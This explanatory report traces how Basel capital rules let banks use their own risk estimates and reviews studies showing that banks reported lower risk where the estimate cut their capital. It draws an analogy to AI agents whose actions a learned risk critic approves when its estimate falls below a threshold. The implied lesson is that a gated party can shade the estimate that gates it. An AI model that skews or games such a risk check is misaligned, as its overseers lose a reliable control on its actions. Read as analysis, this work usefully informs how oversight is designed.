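# When a party's own risk estimate decides what it may do: bank capital rules and AI agents

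## How a bank's own risk estimate came to set its capital

Bank capital is money that a bank's owners have put into the business or left in it, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Regulators set a capital requirement, which is the minimum share of a bank's assets that owners' money must fund. Since the late 1990s supervisors have allowed large banks to calculate part of this requirement with their own risk models, so a bank that estimates less risk may lend or trade more on the same capital. Some AI systems now use a similar arrangement. A learned model estimates the risk of an action the system proposes, and the action goes ahead if the estimate is low enough. In banking, the rules make it possible to calculate exactly how much a bank gains from a lower estimate.

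### What capital is for

Suppose a bank has 100 of loans, funded by 92 of deposits and other debt and 8 of capital. If borrowers fail to repay 5, the owners bear the whole loss, and the remaining 95 still covers the debt. If borrowers fail to repay 10, the remaining 90 doesn't cover the debt, and the bank is insolvent.

Banks lose money on some loans every year. In *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), the Basel Committee calls the average yearly loss the expected loss, which a bank can forecast and cover through its interest rates and provisions. Losses above that average in a bad year are unexpected losses, and capital is meant to cover these. (The Committee is a body of central bankers and bank supervisors that the Group of Ten countries founded in the mid-1970s. Its standards have no force until national authorities adopt them.) The Committee considers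 it wasteful to hold enough capital to survive the loss of every loan at once, because such a year is so unlikely. Somebody therefore has to choose how bad a year the capital should cover.

Bank owners, left to themselves, have reason to choose a lenient capital standard. In *New Governance, Financial Regulation, and Challenges to Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Robert Weber (2010) explains that depositors have little reason to demand a safer bank because deposit insurance and central-bank support protect them, while taxpayers may have to pay for a failure. Weber cites figures that put the equity of US banks at 18.3% of assets in 1914 and 6.9% in 1985, and links much of the drop in the 1940s to deposit insurance. Capital requirements are meant to replace the pressure that depositors no longer put on banks.

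### Fixed weights and the riskiest loan in the class

The simplest requirement compares capital with total assets, but it treats a government bond and a loan to a struggling builder alike. In 1988 the Committee's first international agreement, Basel I, introduced risk weights. A bank multiplied the value of each asset by a percentage, its risk weight, and needed capital of at least 8% of the total. The weights were 0, 10, 20, 50 and 100%. US regulators gave Treasury securities a weight of 0%, claims on US banks 20%, ordinary home mortgages 50% and loans to companies 100%. For every 100 lent, a bank therefore needed capital of 0, 1.60, 4 and 8 respectively.

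Under Basel I, all loans in a class required the same proportion of capital, regardless of risk. A bank needed capital equal to 8% of a loan whether the company borrowing had a 0.05% chance of defaulting within a year or a 5% chance, yet the riskier company paid much more interest. A bank that wanted the highest return on its owners' money would therefore look for the riskiest borrowers in each class, as critics soon pointed out (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021, *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*). Banks could also reduce the capital they needed by changing the legal form of a position while leaving its risk much the same. In an example Weber takes from the economist Robert Merton, a bank receives the return on a group of mortgages through a swap, a contract to exchange payments, and needs only an eighth of the capital it would need if it owned the mortgages.

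Finer classes would have helped with the first problem, and regulators could have drawn them. But by the mid-1990s, many regulators had stopped believing that they could write rules fast enough, a change Weber documents through the speeches of US officials. Banks were moving into derivatives and trading, where positions changed from hour to hour, and had built their own models to keep track. In 1994 Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, argued that if capital rules became more intricate, banks would mostly find more intricate ways around them, and that supervisors should look to the banks' risk management. Regulators also worried that strict rules would drive business to competitors. Weber describes their faith in the models as "cautious, but untested", which seems fair for 1994, since few of those models had been tested in a severe crisis.

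### Trading risk, 1996

The first capital requirements based on banks' own risk estimates were for trading. In 1993 the Basel Committee proposed a standardized calculation for market risk, the risk of loss from movements in prices. Banks objected that their own models were more accurate. The Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) records that, at the industry's request, a bank could use its in-house model instead, within limits. US regulators went further in their final rule, published in the Federal Register (1996), which required any bank with significant market risk to use its own model.

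These models estimate value at risk (VaR), the loss that a trading portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability. The Committee chose a probability of 1% and a holding period of ten trading days. A VaR of 10 million means that, according to the model, the bank has a 1% chance of losing more than 10 million over the next ten trading days, but it does not measure how much more the bank could lose.

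The bank then held capital equal to the previous day's VaR or three times the average VaR of the preceding sixty business days, whichever was higher. With a steady VaR of 10 million, the capital charge was 30 million. If a revised model estimated the same portfolio's VaR at 8 million, the charge fell to 24 million after sixty business days.

Banks complained about the multiplier of three, and some argued that their models were precise enough to need none. The Committee replied that extreme price moves are more common than a normal distribution implies, that volatilities and correlations can change abruptly, and that most models ignored trading within the day. Weber regards the number three as largely a political compromise that had no scientific justification when the Committee picked it. The multiplier applies to the bank's own estimate, so if that estimate is half of what it should be,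 the capital requirement is too. The Committee did provide for one correction from outside the model, a backtest, which compares past estimates with actual results. Poor backtest results could raise the multiplier to four.

### From a borrower's default risk to a capital charge

In 2004 the Basel Committee agreed Basel II, which extended the use of banks' own risk estimates to loans. The Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (2006) kept the 8% minimum and was designed to leave total capital in the banking system about the same while giving banks an incentive to move to the more advanced methods. A bank could stay with the standardized approach, in which the regulator sets the risk weights, or apply to use the internal ratings-based approach (IRB), in which the bank's own estimates are inputs to a formula.

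IRB delegates less than the 1996 rule did. For trading, the bank supplied the whole model. For loans, the Committee wrote the model and the bank fills in up to four numbers:

- Probability of default (PD) is the chance that the borrower defaults within a year.
- Loss given default (LGD) is the share of the debt that the bank would then fail to recover.
- Exposure at default (EAD) is the amount that the borrower would owe at that moment, including any part of a credit line that the borrower is likely to draw first.
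- Maturity (M) is the remaining life of the loan in years.

Under the "foundation" version of IRB a bank estimates only the PD of its corporate borrowers and takes standard values for the rest. Under the "advanced" version it estimates all four. Multiplying the first three gives the expected loss. The formula for corporate loans goes on from there to the unexpected loss, and with its terms slightly rearranged it reads:

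K = (LGD × stressed PD − LGD × PD) × maturity factor

stressed PD = N[ (G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R) ]

maturity factor = (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b)

K is the capital requirement per unit of exposure. The risk weight is 12.5 × K, because 12.5 is the inverse of 8%.

The second line converts the bank's PD, which describes an average year, into the default rate to expect in a terrible one. It builds on Merton's idea from the 1970s that a company defaults when the value of its assets falls below what it owes. If changes in asset value follow a normal distribution, every PD corresponds to a threshold on the bell curve, and G, the inverse of the normal distribution function, gives that threshold. For a PD of 1%, the threshold lies 2.33 standard deviations below the mean.

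R, the asset correlation, measures how much each company's fortune depends on the general economy. The Committee set R with a formula that, for larger companies, simplifies to 0.12 + 0.12 × e^(−50 × PD). R falls from 24% for the safest borrowers to 12% for the weakest, because the Committee reasoned that weak companies tend to fail for reasons specific to them. G(0.999) represents an economy so bad that a worse one should occur only once in a thousand years. The capital formula combines the threshold with this bad economy, and N, the normal distribution function, turns the result back into a probability.

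The formula subtracts the expected loss, LGD × PD, from the stressed loss, since provisions and interest should already cover the expected loss. The maturity factor then raises the charge for longer loans, whose borrowers have more time to deteriorate. Its b term, (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)², is larger for safe borrowers because their credit quality has more room to decline.

The Committee said it chose a level as high as 99.9% partly to protect against errors in the banks' estimates. That protection has the same weakness as the multiplier of three. The formula applies the stress to whatever PD the bank reports, so a lower reported PD leads to a lower stressed PD.

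### What half a percentage point is worth

Suppose a bank makes a corporate loan of 100 with an LGD of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years. If the bank estimates a PD of 1%, R is 0.193 and the stressed PD is 14.0%. In the terrible year the bank expects to lose 45% of 14.0, or 6.31. Subtracting the expected loss of 0.45 leaves 5.86, and multiplying by the maturity factor of 1.26 brings the charge to 7.39. The risk weight is 92.32%.

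If the bank instead estimates a PD of 0.5% for the same borrower and loan, the stressed PD drops to 9.8% and the loss net of expected loss drops to 4.17. After a maturity factor of 1.33, the charge is 5.57 and the risk weight is 69.61%. Both risk weights match those in the Basel Committee's *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019).

The lower estimate reduces the capital required per 100 lent by 1.82, or about a quarter, so the capital that supported 100 of lending now supports about 133. Basel II also multiplied IRB risk-weighted assets by 1.06, which increases the reduction to 1.93. Under Basel I the charge would have been 8 regardless of the bank's estimate.

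The same calculation at other PDs shows where a change in the estimate matters most:

| PD | Stressed PD | Risk weight | Capital per 100 lent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 2.0% | 19.65% | 1.57 |
| 0.10% | 3.4% | 29.65% | 2.37 |
| 0.50% | 9.8% | 69.61% | 5.57 |
| 1.00% | 14.0% | 92.32% | 7.39 |
| 5.00% | 28.4% | 149.86% | 11.99 |
| 10.00% | 41.2% | 193.09% | 15.45 |

The curve rises steeply at first and then flattens. To take about ten points off the risk weight, a bank must lower a PD of 6% by a full percentage point, a PD of 1% by a quarter of a point, and a PD of 0.1% by a twentieth of a point. Most of this shape comes from the stress calculation. A terrible year multiplies the default rate by 34 for the very safe borrowers in the second row of the table, but only by about four for the weak borrowers in the last row, because weak borrowers also default often in ordinary years. The higher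 correlation and larger maturity factor for safe borrowers raise the low end of the curve further, which makes its first stretch steeper because the curve starts from zero.

Much ordinary corporate lending falls in that range. The median PD in the German loans that Behn and colleagues studied was 0.38%. At that level, a 22% higher PD raises the capital requirement by 12.5%. Small differences are also the hardest to check. Among 1,000 borrowers, the difference between PDs of 0.05% and 0.10% is one extra default every two years.

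### How a bank got permission to use its estimates

The Basel Committee's *The First Pillar*, the part of Basel II that contains the minimum requirements, required banks to get their supervisor's explicit approval before using IRB. Basel II took effect in Germany in 2007. Of the 1,603 German banks in Behn and colleagues' sample, 45 applied for approval. These were the largest banks, and they accounted for about half of the loans.

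Each applicant first gave the supervisor a plan that divided its lending into portfolios, typically by business unit, with a timetable of at most five years for moving them to IRB. To get a portfolio's models approved, the bank had to show that it had used them internally for at least three years and that they were suitable for measuring and managing credit risk. Supervisors then examined the models and kept a portfolio off IRB if the results were unsatisfactory or there was too little data. After approval, every existing and new loan in the portfolio moved to IRB permanently, and the bank could not move individual loans in or out. The bank had to validate each model every year and adjust it if defaults or losses did not match the estimates.

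These conditions are serious, and requiring three years of internal use is sensible because the estimates did not yet set the bank's capital requirement during that time. However, the conditions apply to models, and a large bank could have more than 100 of them, with thousands of parameters. Once a supervisor had approved a model, each new PD it produced fed into the capital requirement without separate approval. The estimates also involved some judgment. A PD model for companies relies mainly on their financial statements, but it may include an assessment of management quality. Loan officers could also override a result they thought unreasonable, although the regulator might demand a revision if they did so too often.

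Banks moved loan portfolios one at a time to the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, so for some years a bank's estimated probabilities of default (PDs) set its capital for some loans but not others. Behn and colleagues used this overlap to test whether banks underreported PDs, and found that they did. The IRB approach remains in use, with tighter limits.

### A license to act

Bank capital rules are an example of a more general pattern, which this report calls a "license to act": a party may proceed, or proceed under looser requirements, if a risk estimate is low enough. This report is concerned with cases where the estimate comes from the party that wants to proceed, or from a model that this party built or can influence. Relying on that party's estimate has an advantage, because the party usually knows most about the risk, and a fixed rule that ignores this knowledge will be too strict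 on some safe activities and too lenient on some dangerous ones. But the estimate may be inaccurate or manipulated. Behn and colleagues quote the economists Kashyap, Rajan and Stein, who wrote in 2008 that risk-based capital works well only if a bank's model yields "accurate and not-easily-manipulated estimates".

A license can be graded or yes-or-no. IRB grants a graded license. The bank may make the loan whether its PD is 1% or 0.5%, and the estimate changes only how much capital the bank must hold against it. Any reduction in the estimate therefore benefits the bank, and if the estimate turns out to be too low, the bank still has some capital against the loan. A yes-or-no license allows an action only if the estimate is below a threshold, so a small change in the estimate matters only when it is close to that threshold. If the action is wrongly allowed, there is no reserve to cover the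 loss unless someone has set one aside separately. The two forms can occur together. A bank's capital charges vary by loan, but its total capital must not fall below 8% of its risk-weighted assets, so for a bank near that limit, a lower PD may decide whether it can make another loan at all.

The yes-or-no form suits AI systems because a program either runs a command or does not. The license comes from a risk critic, a learned model whose estimate of a proposed action's risk determines whether the action may go ahead. For example, if a software agent proposes to delete a folder and the critic estimates a 2% chance of harm, the deletion proceeds under a 5% threshold.

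## Whether banks report lower risk when the estimate sets their capital

Under the IRB rules, a bank gains from a low estimate, but a low estimate doesn't prove that the bank sought that gain. Its model may be poor, or the year may turn out worse than anyone expected. Underestimation is an estimate below the true risk, whatever the cause. Underreporting is underestimation that serves the interest of whoever reports the estimate. Both are hard to demonstrate because nobody can observe a company's true PD, only whether the company defaults within the year.

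Researchers have therefore compared banks' estimates with three other things:

- Outcomes. If the average PD in a large group of borrowers is 1% and 2% of them default year after year, the estimates were too low. One bad year proves little, since a recession can catch an honest bank out. Among very safe borrowers defaults are so rare that the comparison needs a great many loans.
- Other banks' estimates for the same borrower. Bad luck no longer matters here, because both banks are judging the same company at the same time. But the comparison shows only which bank is lower. If all of them underestimate by the same amount, none stands out.
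- The interest rate on the loan. A bank that expects losses charges for them, so a high rate beside a low PD suggests that the bank knew more than it reported. Rates also depend on competition, on the terms of the loan and on what the bank pays for its own funds.

### German loans, 2008 to 2012

Behn and colleagues applied all three tests to German corporate loans. Germany's central bank keeps a register of exposures of at least €1.5 million, and from 2008 banks also had to report the PD, the risk weight, the collateral and any losses. The main analysis uses only the 45 banks that adopted IRB. It compares their IRB loans with loans they still had under the standardized approach, where their PDs did not yet affect capital.

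| Year | IRB loans: average PD | IRB loans: defaulted | Standardized loans: average PD | Standardized loans: defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1.53% | 3.05% | 2.65% | 2.57% |
| 2009 | 1.93% | 2.89% | 2.92% | 2.48% |
| 2010 | 1.99% | 2.30% | 2.64% | 1.73% |
| 2011 | 1.74% | 2.51% | 2.39% | 1.88% |
| 2012 | 1.60% | 2.13% | 2.37% | 1.93% |

The IRB estimates were too low in every year, and in 2008 they were half of what they should have been. The estimates for standardized loans were about right in 2008 and too high afterwards. Germany's economy was recovering from 2009, and models that learn from past defaults normally overestimate risk in a recovery. An unexpected recession should have made both sets of estimates too low. The IRB estimates were too low even though their models were slightly better at telling the companies that later defaulted from those that didn't, because a model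 can rank borrowers well and still set every PD too low.

The two groups might still have contained different kinds of companies, so Behn and colleagues looked at companies that borrowed from two of these banks at once, with one loan under IRB and the other in a portfolio still awaiting approval. Both banks were estimating the same PD. Loan contracts commonly treat a default on one loan as a default on all, so neither bank had reason to think the company safer on its own loan. Across 50,798 yearly observations of such loans, the PD was 29% lower where it set capital. The gap was 22% after the researchers also adjusted for each bank's general tendency to estimate high or low in a given year. At the sample's median PD, undoing the 29% gap would raise the capital requirement from 5.19 to 6.09 per 100 of unsecured lending.

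Losses were not lower where the estimates were lower. The banks' first write-offs were about the same in both groups, and after later corrections the loss rate on IRB portfolios was 0.64 to 0.78 percentage points higher. In 2013 the European Central Bank reviewed the books of 25 German banks and made them add about €3 billion to their provisions for corporate loans. Banks with a larger share of IRB loans tended to have to add more.

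The banks also charged more interest on IRB loans, an average of 8.8% compared with 7.9% on standardized loans. For the same company in the same year, the IRB lender charged one to two percentage points more. Behn and colleagues conclude that the banks were aware of the risk that their PDs left out. The interest comparison is the weakest of their three. The register contains no interest rates, so they reconstructed them from repayment schedules and each company's total interest payments, and only 1,677 observations remained for the same-company comparison. The extra interest can make up for the lower capital only if the bank keeps the money, and the IRB banks paid out 40% of their profits to shareholders.

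### Where the estimates were furthest off

If banks understate risk to save capital, they should understate it most where a low estimate saves the most. Under the IRB formula, a small cut in PD lowers the capital requirement most for safe borrowers, so Behn and colleagues sorted the 237,985 yearly observations of IRB loans into four equal groups by reported PD. They then recalculated the capital requirement using each group's actual default rate.

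| Reported PD | Defaults as a multiple of the estimate | Capital per 100 at the reported PD | Capital per 100 at the actual default rate | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.12% | about 9 | 1.9 | 6.1 | €24.4 billion |
| 0.12–0.39% | 4.5 | 3.9 | 7.8 | €5.7 billion |
| 0.39–1.14% | 2.7 | 6.7 | 9.4 | €3.4 billion |
| Above 1.14% | 1.2 | 13.5 | 14.3 | €1.2 billion |

In the lowest group, the banks' average estimate was 0.06%, but 0.53% of the borrowers defaulted. The group also contained more than half of all the unsecured lending, so it accounts for most of the missing capital. For the four groups together, required capital would have risen by 76%, from €45.6 billion to €80.3 billion.

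The ninefold gap and the €34.7 billion total probably both overstate the problem somewhat. Every estimate contains errors, so the group with the lowest estimates includes companies whose PDs came out too low by accident. Honest but imprecise estimates would therefore produce part of the gap. But the highest group would likewise include companies whose PDs were too high, so accidental errors alone would make defaults there fall below the banks' estimates, and they exceeded them. The total is probably inflated because the formula calls for the default rate of an average year and the sample includes a recession. The recession is unlikely to explain most of the total, since the standardized loans at the same banks went through it with fewer defaults than estimated.

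When several banks had IRB loans to the same company in the same year, those with less capital reported lower PDs for it. So did banks that earned more of their income from lending and less from fees and trading. Both patterns fit a motive to save capital, because these banks had the most to gain from it. Larger IRB banks, however, reported somewhat higher PDs, perhaps because they had other ways to reduce their capital requirements.

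### New loans and existing loans

Behn and colleagues found no sign that banks lowered the PDs of their existing loans once IRB applied. When a loan's portfolio moved from the standardized approach to IRB, its PD did not change significantly the next time the bank reassessed the company. Supervisors would probably have noticed if PDs had fallen across a whole portfolio in the month it changed regime.

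Among new IRB loans, however, PDs underestimated defaults more for those that banks made in 2007, the first year of Basel II, than for those made in 2006. The difference was about 0.8 percentage points by 2009 and about one point by 2010. In 2010 the estimates for the 2006 loans were almost exactly right on average, so nearly all the underestimation was in loans made after the reform.

Standardized loans from 2007 don't show the same deterioration, which is evidence against the explanation that banks made worse loans that year because it was the end of a boom. The figures for 2010 are better evidence than those for 2009, which are too imprecise to exclude an effect of the same size in standardized loans.

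It is less clear how a bank gets a lower PD for a new loan from a model that it can't change without permission. Behn and colleagues suggest that it happens through the inputs. For example, a loan officer has less reason to record doubts about a company's managers once those doubts raise the bank's capital requirement. The researchers do not observe this directly. Banks could also lower their PDs through their choice of model and data.

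The lower requirements also led banks to lend more. Between the two years before the reform and the two years after it, lending by IRB banks grew about 9% more than lending by banks that stayed on the standardized approach. This comparison is not convincing on its own, because the average IRB bank had a hundred times the assets of the average bank in the other group. But within IRB banks, loans in IRB portfolios also grew about 8% more than loans in portfolios that had not yet moved to IRB. The extra lending went mainly to companies with low PDs. Regulators had wanted banks to move toward safer borrowers, but banks underestimated risk most for these low-PD companies.

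### Other explanations for the German results

Behn and colleagues think banks used their discretion under IRB to hold less capital, but they do not accuse the banks of fraud. They also consider several other explanations, and their tests rule out some more convincingly than others.

The difference between the 2006 and 2007 loans counts against the possibility that banks persuaded supervisors to approve the most optimistic models first, because an optimistic model would have been optimistic about both. Banks might also have favored models that set PDs too low for safe borrowers and too high for risky ones. Such a model passes any check on its average but still lowers required capital because of the formula's shape. This may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, since the IRB estimates were not right on average.

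A winner's curse is harder to rule out. Suppose five banks assess a company honestly and arrive at PDs between 0.2% and 0.6%. Under IRB, the bank with the 0.2% estimate needs the least capital, so it can make the best offer. It makes the loan, and only its estimate enters the register. The recorded PDs are then too low even though every bank was honest. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened, but argue that the interest rates suggest the banks were aware of the risk. The higher rates on IRB loans are indeed hard to reconcile with the idea that these banks won business because they thought the borrower was safe. However, the rates are reconstructed, so this argument depends on their accuracy.

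Rigidity is a possible but unlikely cause of the models' failure. On this explanation, approval froze the models, so banks could adapt their interest rates to new information but not their PDs, and more freedom should have helped. The researchers compared the foundation version of IRB with the advanced version, which leaves more to the bank. Under the advanced version, risk weights were lower and losses higher, so the gap between them was wider. This doesn't exclude rigidity, because in three of the five years the PDs were less accurate under the foundation version, and most of the differences lost statistical significance when the researchers compared loans to the same company.

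The higher interest on IRB loans might also have compensated banks for a different risk, that many borrowers would default at the same time. Loans with that risk should default more often than others in a downturn and less often in a recovery. The IRB loans defaulted more often in both, which is fairly strong evidence against this explanation.

Supervisors may have played a part. They examined hundreds of models one at a time and did not see interest rates, so the banks may have outmatched them. They may also have been too close to the banks, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. It is less likely that they let low estimates pass on purpose, as a reward for moving to IRB. Behn and colleagues cite speeches by central bankers and the reforms that followed, all of which treat the low estimates as unwelcome. Behn and colleagues also doubt that models built by supervisors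 would have done better, because banks would have adapted their lending to those models too, but they did not test this.

The best-supported finding from the German data is that banks' risk estimates were lower where they set capital, even though actual risk was not lower. It remains uncertain how far individual bankers intended this, but their intent makes little difference to the banks' safety, because the banks held too little capital for their risk either way.

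### Lenders who share a loan

In a syndicated loan, several banks each fund a share of one loan. Each bank has to estimate the same borrower's probability of default (PD), so regulators can compare the estimates.

The first careful comparison for large US banks gives only modest support to the idea that some banks report low risk estimates. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, used a Federal Reserve survey from May 2011 in which nine large banks gave their estimates for 659 shared loans. The banks disagreed a lot. The median probability of default (PD) was 0.36%, and in half of all pairs of estimates for the same loan, the two PDs differed by more than about 0.17 percentage points. In over a tenth of the pairs, they differed by more than a full point. But the differences mostly had no consistent direction. Only three of the other eight banks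 differed significantly from the median bank, two with PDs that were lower by 0.62 and 0.33 points and one with PDs that were higher by 0.45.

Estimates of loss given default (LGD) differed more systematically. One bank's LGDs were on average 12.8 percentage points below the median bank's, and another's were 17.4 points above. For the same loans, the bank with the highest LGDs would have needed twice as much capital as the bank with the lowest. Firestone and Rezende think at least some of this variation is legitimate. Banks differ in how they manage risk, and those with low LGDs also took larger shares of the loans, as one would expect if they believed their own estimates.

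Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, tested whether a bank's risk estimates, relative to those of other banks in the same loan syndicate, depend on its capital. They used a much larger dataset, covering 14,870 loans and fifteen banks, with quarterly reports from 2010 to 2013. For each loan, they measured how far each bank's estimated probability of default (PD) was from the syndicate median and compared that distance with the bank's Tier 1 ratio, which is its core capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. For each percentage point lower the ratio was, the bank's PDs were on average 0.07 points lower relative to the median. The pattern also appeared within individual banks over time, so a permanently bolder attitude to risk at weakly capitalized banks can't explain it.

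These results are compatible with those of Firestone and Rezende, who did not examine capital. Even in the larger data set, only three of the fifteen banks had PDs significantly below the median in percentage terms, and the averages ranged from 25% below it to 69% above. Few banks' estimates are consistently low, but a bank's estimates tend to fall when its capital does. The choice of borrowers also matters, because Plosser and Santos found the link with capital mainly in loans to private companies, where outsiders know little and the bank has more room for judgment. In the 2011 survey, fewer than 2% of the companies were private, and 62% were public with a credit rating. Plosser and Santos also found that the link with capital was stronger for large loans and for loans that the borrower had drawn.

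The American and German findings seem to contradict each other on one point because the two studies measure different things. Plosser and Santos found the link with capital to be stronger for riskier borrowers, while in Germany the estimates were furthest off for the safest. The American figures are in percentage points, and a bank has to lower a high PD by far more points than a low one to save the same capital. The German figures are proportions, so a cut from 0.5% to 0.06% counts as 88%, although it is only 0.44 percentage points.

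The American comparison has two weaknesses. It does not include defaults, so the bank with the low PD could in principle be the one that is right. Many of the banks were also still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet set their capital. In slides on the same project, Plosser and Santos report that the result holds separately for banks in the trial period and for approved banks. They argue that a bank in the trial period already has reason to build models that will later produce low requirements. That is plausible, but the German banks had the same reason, and their loans still awaiting approval showed no underestimation.

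Interest rates help show whose risk estimates were right. Plosser and Santos compared the rates on new loans with the reported PDs at eight banks that led enough syndicates for the analysis. Banks with less capital charged more interest per unit of reported PD, as they would if their PDs were too low. Their PDs also explained less of the variation in their rates, which suggests that they priced loans using information they had left out of the PDs. If these banks had just been optimistic about risk, their optimism would have lowered their rates as well as their PDs. With only eight banks, the statistical support is weak, but the result is consistent with the German rates.

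The size of the effect is also uncertain. The 2014 paper puts the largest difference in probability of default between a weakly and a strongly capitalized bank at about one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted assets for a typical loan by a third. The slides put that change at up to 20%. The published version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), keeps the main conclusion that banks underreport risk when capital is short.

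### Trading losses after a fall in equity

Trading estimates are easier to check than loan estimates because the outcome is known the next day. An exception is a day when the trading loss exceeds the bank's reported VaR. With a 99% VaR, there should be one exception per 100 trading days on average, or 0.63 in a 63-day quarter. This rate should be the same for cautious and reckless banks, because a reckless bank should report a higher VaR. Too many exceptions are therefore evidence that the estimate is too low, not merely that the portfolio is risky.

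Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected VaR figures and exceptions from the public filings of 16 large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. They tested whether exceptions become more frequent after a bank's equity falls relative to its assets, controlling for each bank's usual number of exceptions and for conditions that affected all banks in a given quarter. After a bank's ratio of equity to assets fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, compared with an average of 0.54 per quarter.

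Added to the expected 0.63, that makes 1.8 exceptions a quarter, or losses above VaR on nearly 3% of days. If trading results followed a normal distribution, a VaR about 18% too low would produce that frequency. Begley and colleagues estimate roughly 20%. Understating VaR by this much saves most banks only a little capital. In 2008 the capital charge for trading averaged 4.1% of Tier 1 capital, so a fifth of it was less than 1% of Tier 1 capital. At the bank with the largest trading business relative to its capital, the charge was 13.3%. The link between equity and exceptions was stronger at banks where trading mattered more, and after a bank's share price had dropped, when raising new capital is hardest.

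Almost all of this evidence comes from the financial crisis. At least three quarters of the quarterly observations contain no exceptions, while UBS had 25 in one quarter. When Begley and colleagues left out mid-2007 to the end of 2009 and kept their other controls, they could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. The effect may therefore have an innocent explanation. A bank that entered the crisis with bad positions and an outdated model would lose equity and then continue to have exceptions, even if it reported its risk estimates honestly.

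The researchers test the innocent explanation in several ways. The result holds if they exclude 2007, when the models had had no time to adjust, and if they control for the bank's exceptions in earlier quarters. They also test whether banks respond to the penalty for exceptions, which starts at five in a year. A bank that already has four after three quarters can expect to incur the penalty anyway, so it has less to lose by reporting a low VaR. Banks with four to seven exceptions after three quarters averaged 2.48 in the next quarter, while banks with two or three averaged 0.50. A model's quality should not change abruptly between three and four exceptions. However, fewer than 25 observations lie just above that threshold, and exceptions tend to cluster when markets are turbulent. These checks make the innocent explanation look less likely, but the German loan data are stronger evidence because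 both sides of the comparison involve the same company.

### When banks overstated their risk

For much of the time, banks' VaR overstated their risk. Jeremy Berkowitz and James O'Brien (2002), cited by Begley and colleagues, found that six large US banks tended to report too much risk between 1998 and 2000. The banks in Begley and colleagues' own sample had 0.09 exceptions a quarter between 2002 and 2006, or about one in every 700 trading days, when seven were expected. Exceptions rose to 1.52 a quarter in 2007–2009 and fell to 0.15 in 2010–2013. The average over all twelve years is close to the expected 0.63 a quarter, but the average in each of the three periods was far from it.

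Banks gain more from a low risk estimate when capital is scarce, which could explain why they sometimes overstate their VaR and hold more capital than they need to, yet understate risk at other times. In calm years the big banks had capital to spare, and a high VaR helped them avoid the penalty and awkward questions from supervisors. In a crisis capital is scarce and expensive, and a bank may prefer to save some now and risk a penalty later. The German loans fit this account. Reported PDs were too high on average at banks with capital ratios above 16.7%, and the underestimation was worst at the banks with the least capital.

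The rise and fall of exceptions over time is weak evidence of underreporting, because a model that adjusts slowly would produce much the same pattern even if no bank were trying to understate its risk. A model that learns from several years of past prices will overstate risk in the calm after a turbulent period and understate it when the next turbulent period begins. Comparing banks in the same quarter gives better evidence, because slow adjustment doesn't obviously explain why the estimates of the banks with the least equity should be the furthest off.

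## Choosing the risk model and the data it learns from

A bank can lower its risk estimate without entering a false number. For trading, the Basel Committee fixed the probability and holding period of a VaR, but let each bank decide how to simulate losses and how much price history to use beyond a minimum of one year. For loans, a bank decides which past defaults its PD model learns from and which facts about a borrower its staff record. Competent people disagree about many of these decisions, so a bank that knows how each option affects its capital requirement can pick one that lowers the requirement and still give a credible reason for it.

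### Three choices inside a VaR model

Large banks usually estimate VaR by simulation. In historical simulation, a bank applies the price changes of each past day to today's portfolio, ranks the resulting gains and losses, and finds the loss that only 1% of the outcomes exceed. In Monte Carlo simulation, the bank uses past data to estimate how much prices vary and how they move together, then generates many random price changes from those estimates. Monte Carlo covers combinations of price moves that haven't happened, and it handles options better, since their value doesn't change in proportion to prices. But it needs more assumptions and more work, and its results are harder to interpret. Historical simulation needs no assumption about how losses are distributed, but it works only if the future resembles the past.

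A bank can calculate the ten-day VaR directly, as if its positions stayed the same, or calculate a one-day VaR and multiply it by √10, about 3.16. Multiplying by √10 assumes that each day's result is independent of the day before, so in theory it understates risk in turbulent markets. The direct calculation can understate risk at a bank that changes its positions every day.

In *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova collected these choices from the 2002–2019 public reports of 17 large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe, and compared them with the VaR and exceptions the banks reported.

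| Choice | Option with the higher VaR | Difference in VaR | Exceptions under that option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation method | Monte Carlo | about 10% | 55% fewer |
| Ten-day estimate | One-day VaR × √10 | about 13% | 70% fewer |
| Price history | More than one year | about 50% | 38% more |

The differences in VaR are the researchers' most cautious estimates. Monte Carlo and the √10 shortcut were associated with higher VaR and fewer exceptions, as we would expect if they produce more conservative estimates for the same portfolio. Banks that used longer data histories had higher VaR but also more exceptions. Almost none of them changed the length during the period, so this comparison is between different banks, and those with longer histories may have held portfolios that were harder to model.

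The other two results also have weaknesses. The 10% for Monte Carlo comes from the few banks that changed their method and is barely statistically significant. A comparison across banks gives 19%. The ten-day estimate is based on whether a bank published a ten-day VaR or only a one-day figure, which may differ from what it used to calculate capital. US banks also had to calculate the ten-day VaR explicitly from 2013, so some of the variation reflects that rule rather than the banks' choices.

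A lower VaR seldom led to a penalty. Five exceptions in a year trigger a penalty, and the banks averaged 0.35 a quarter, or 1.4 a year. A bank could therefore choose an option that doubled its exceptions and still expect to stay below five in most years. The average was higher during the crisis, at about 1.1 exceptions a quarter from 2007 to 2010.

Banks with less equity more often chose options associated with lower VaR. A bank with half the equity ratio of another was an estimated 14 to 24 percentage points less likely to use each of the more cautious options. For the simulation method and the ten-day estimate, the link also appeared within the same bank over time, but the link for the ten-day estimate disappeared under a different statistical model.

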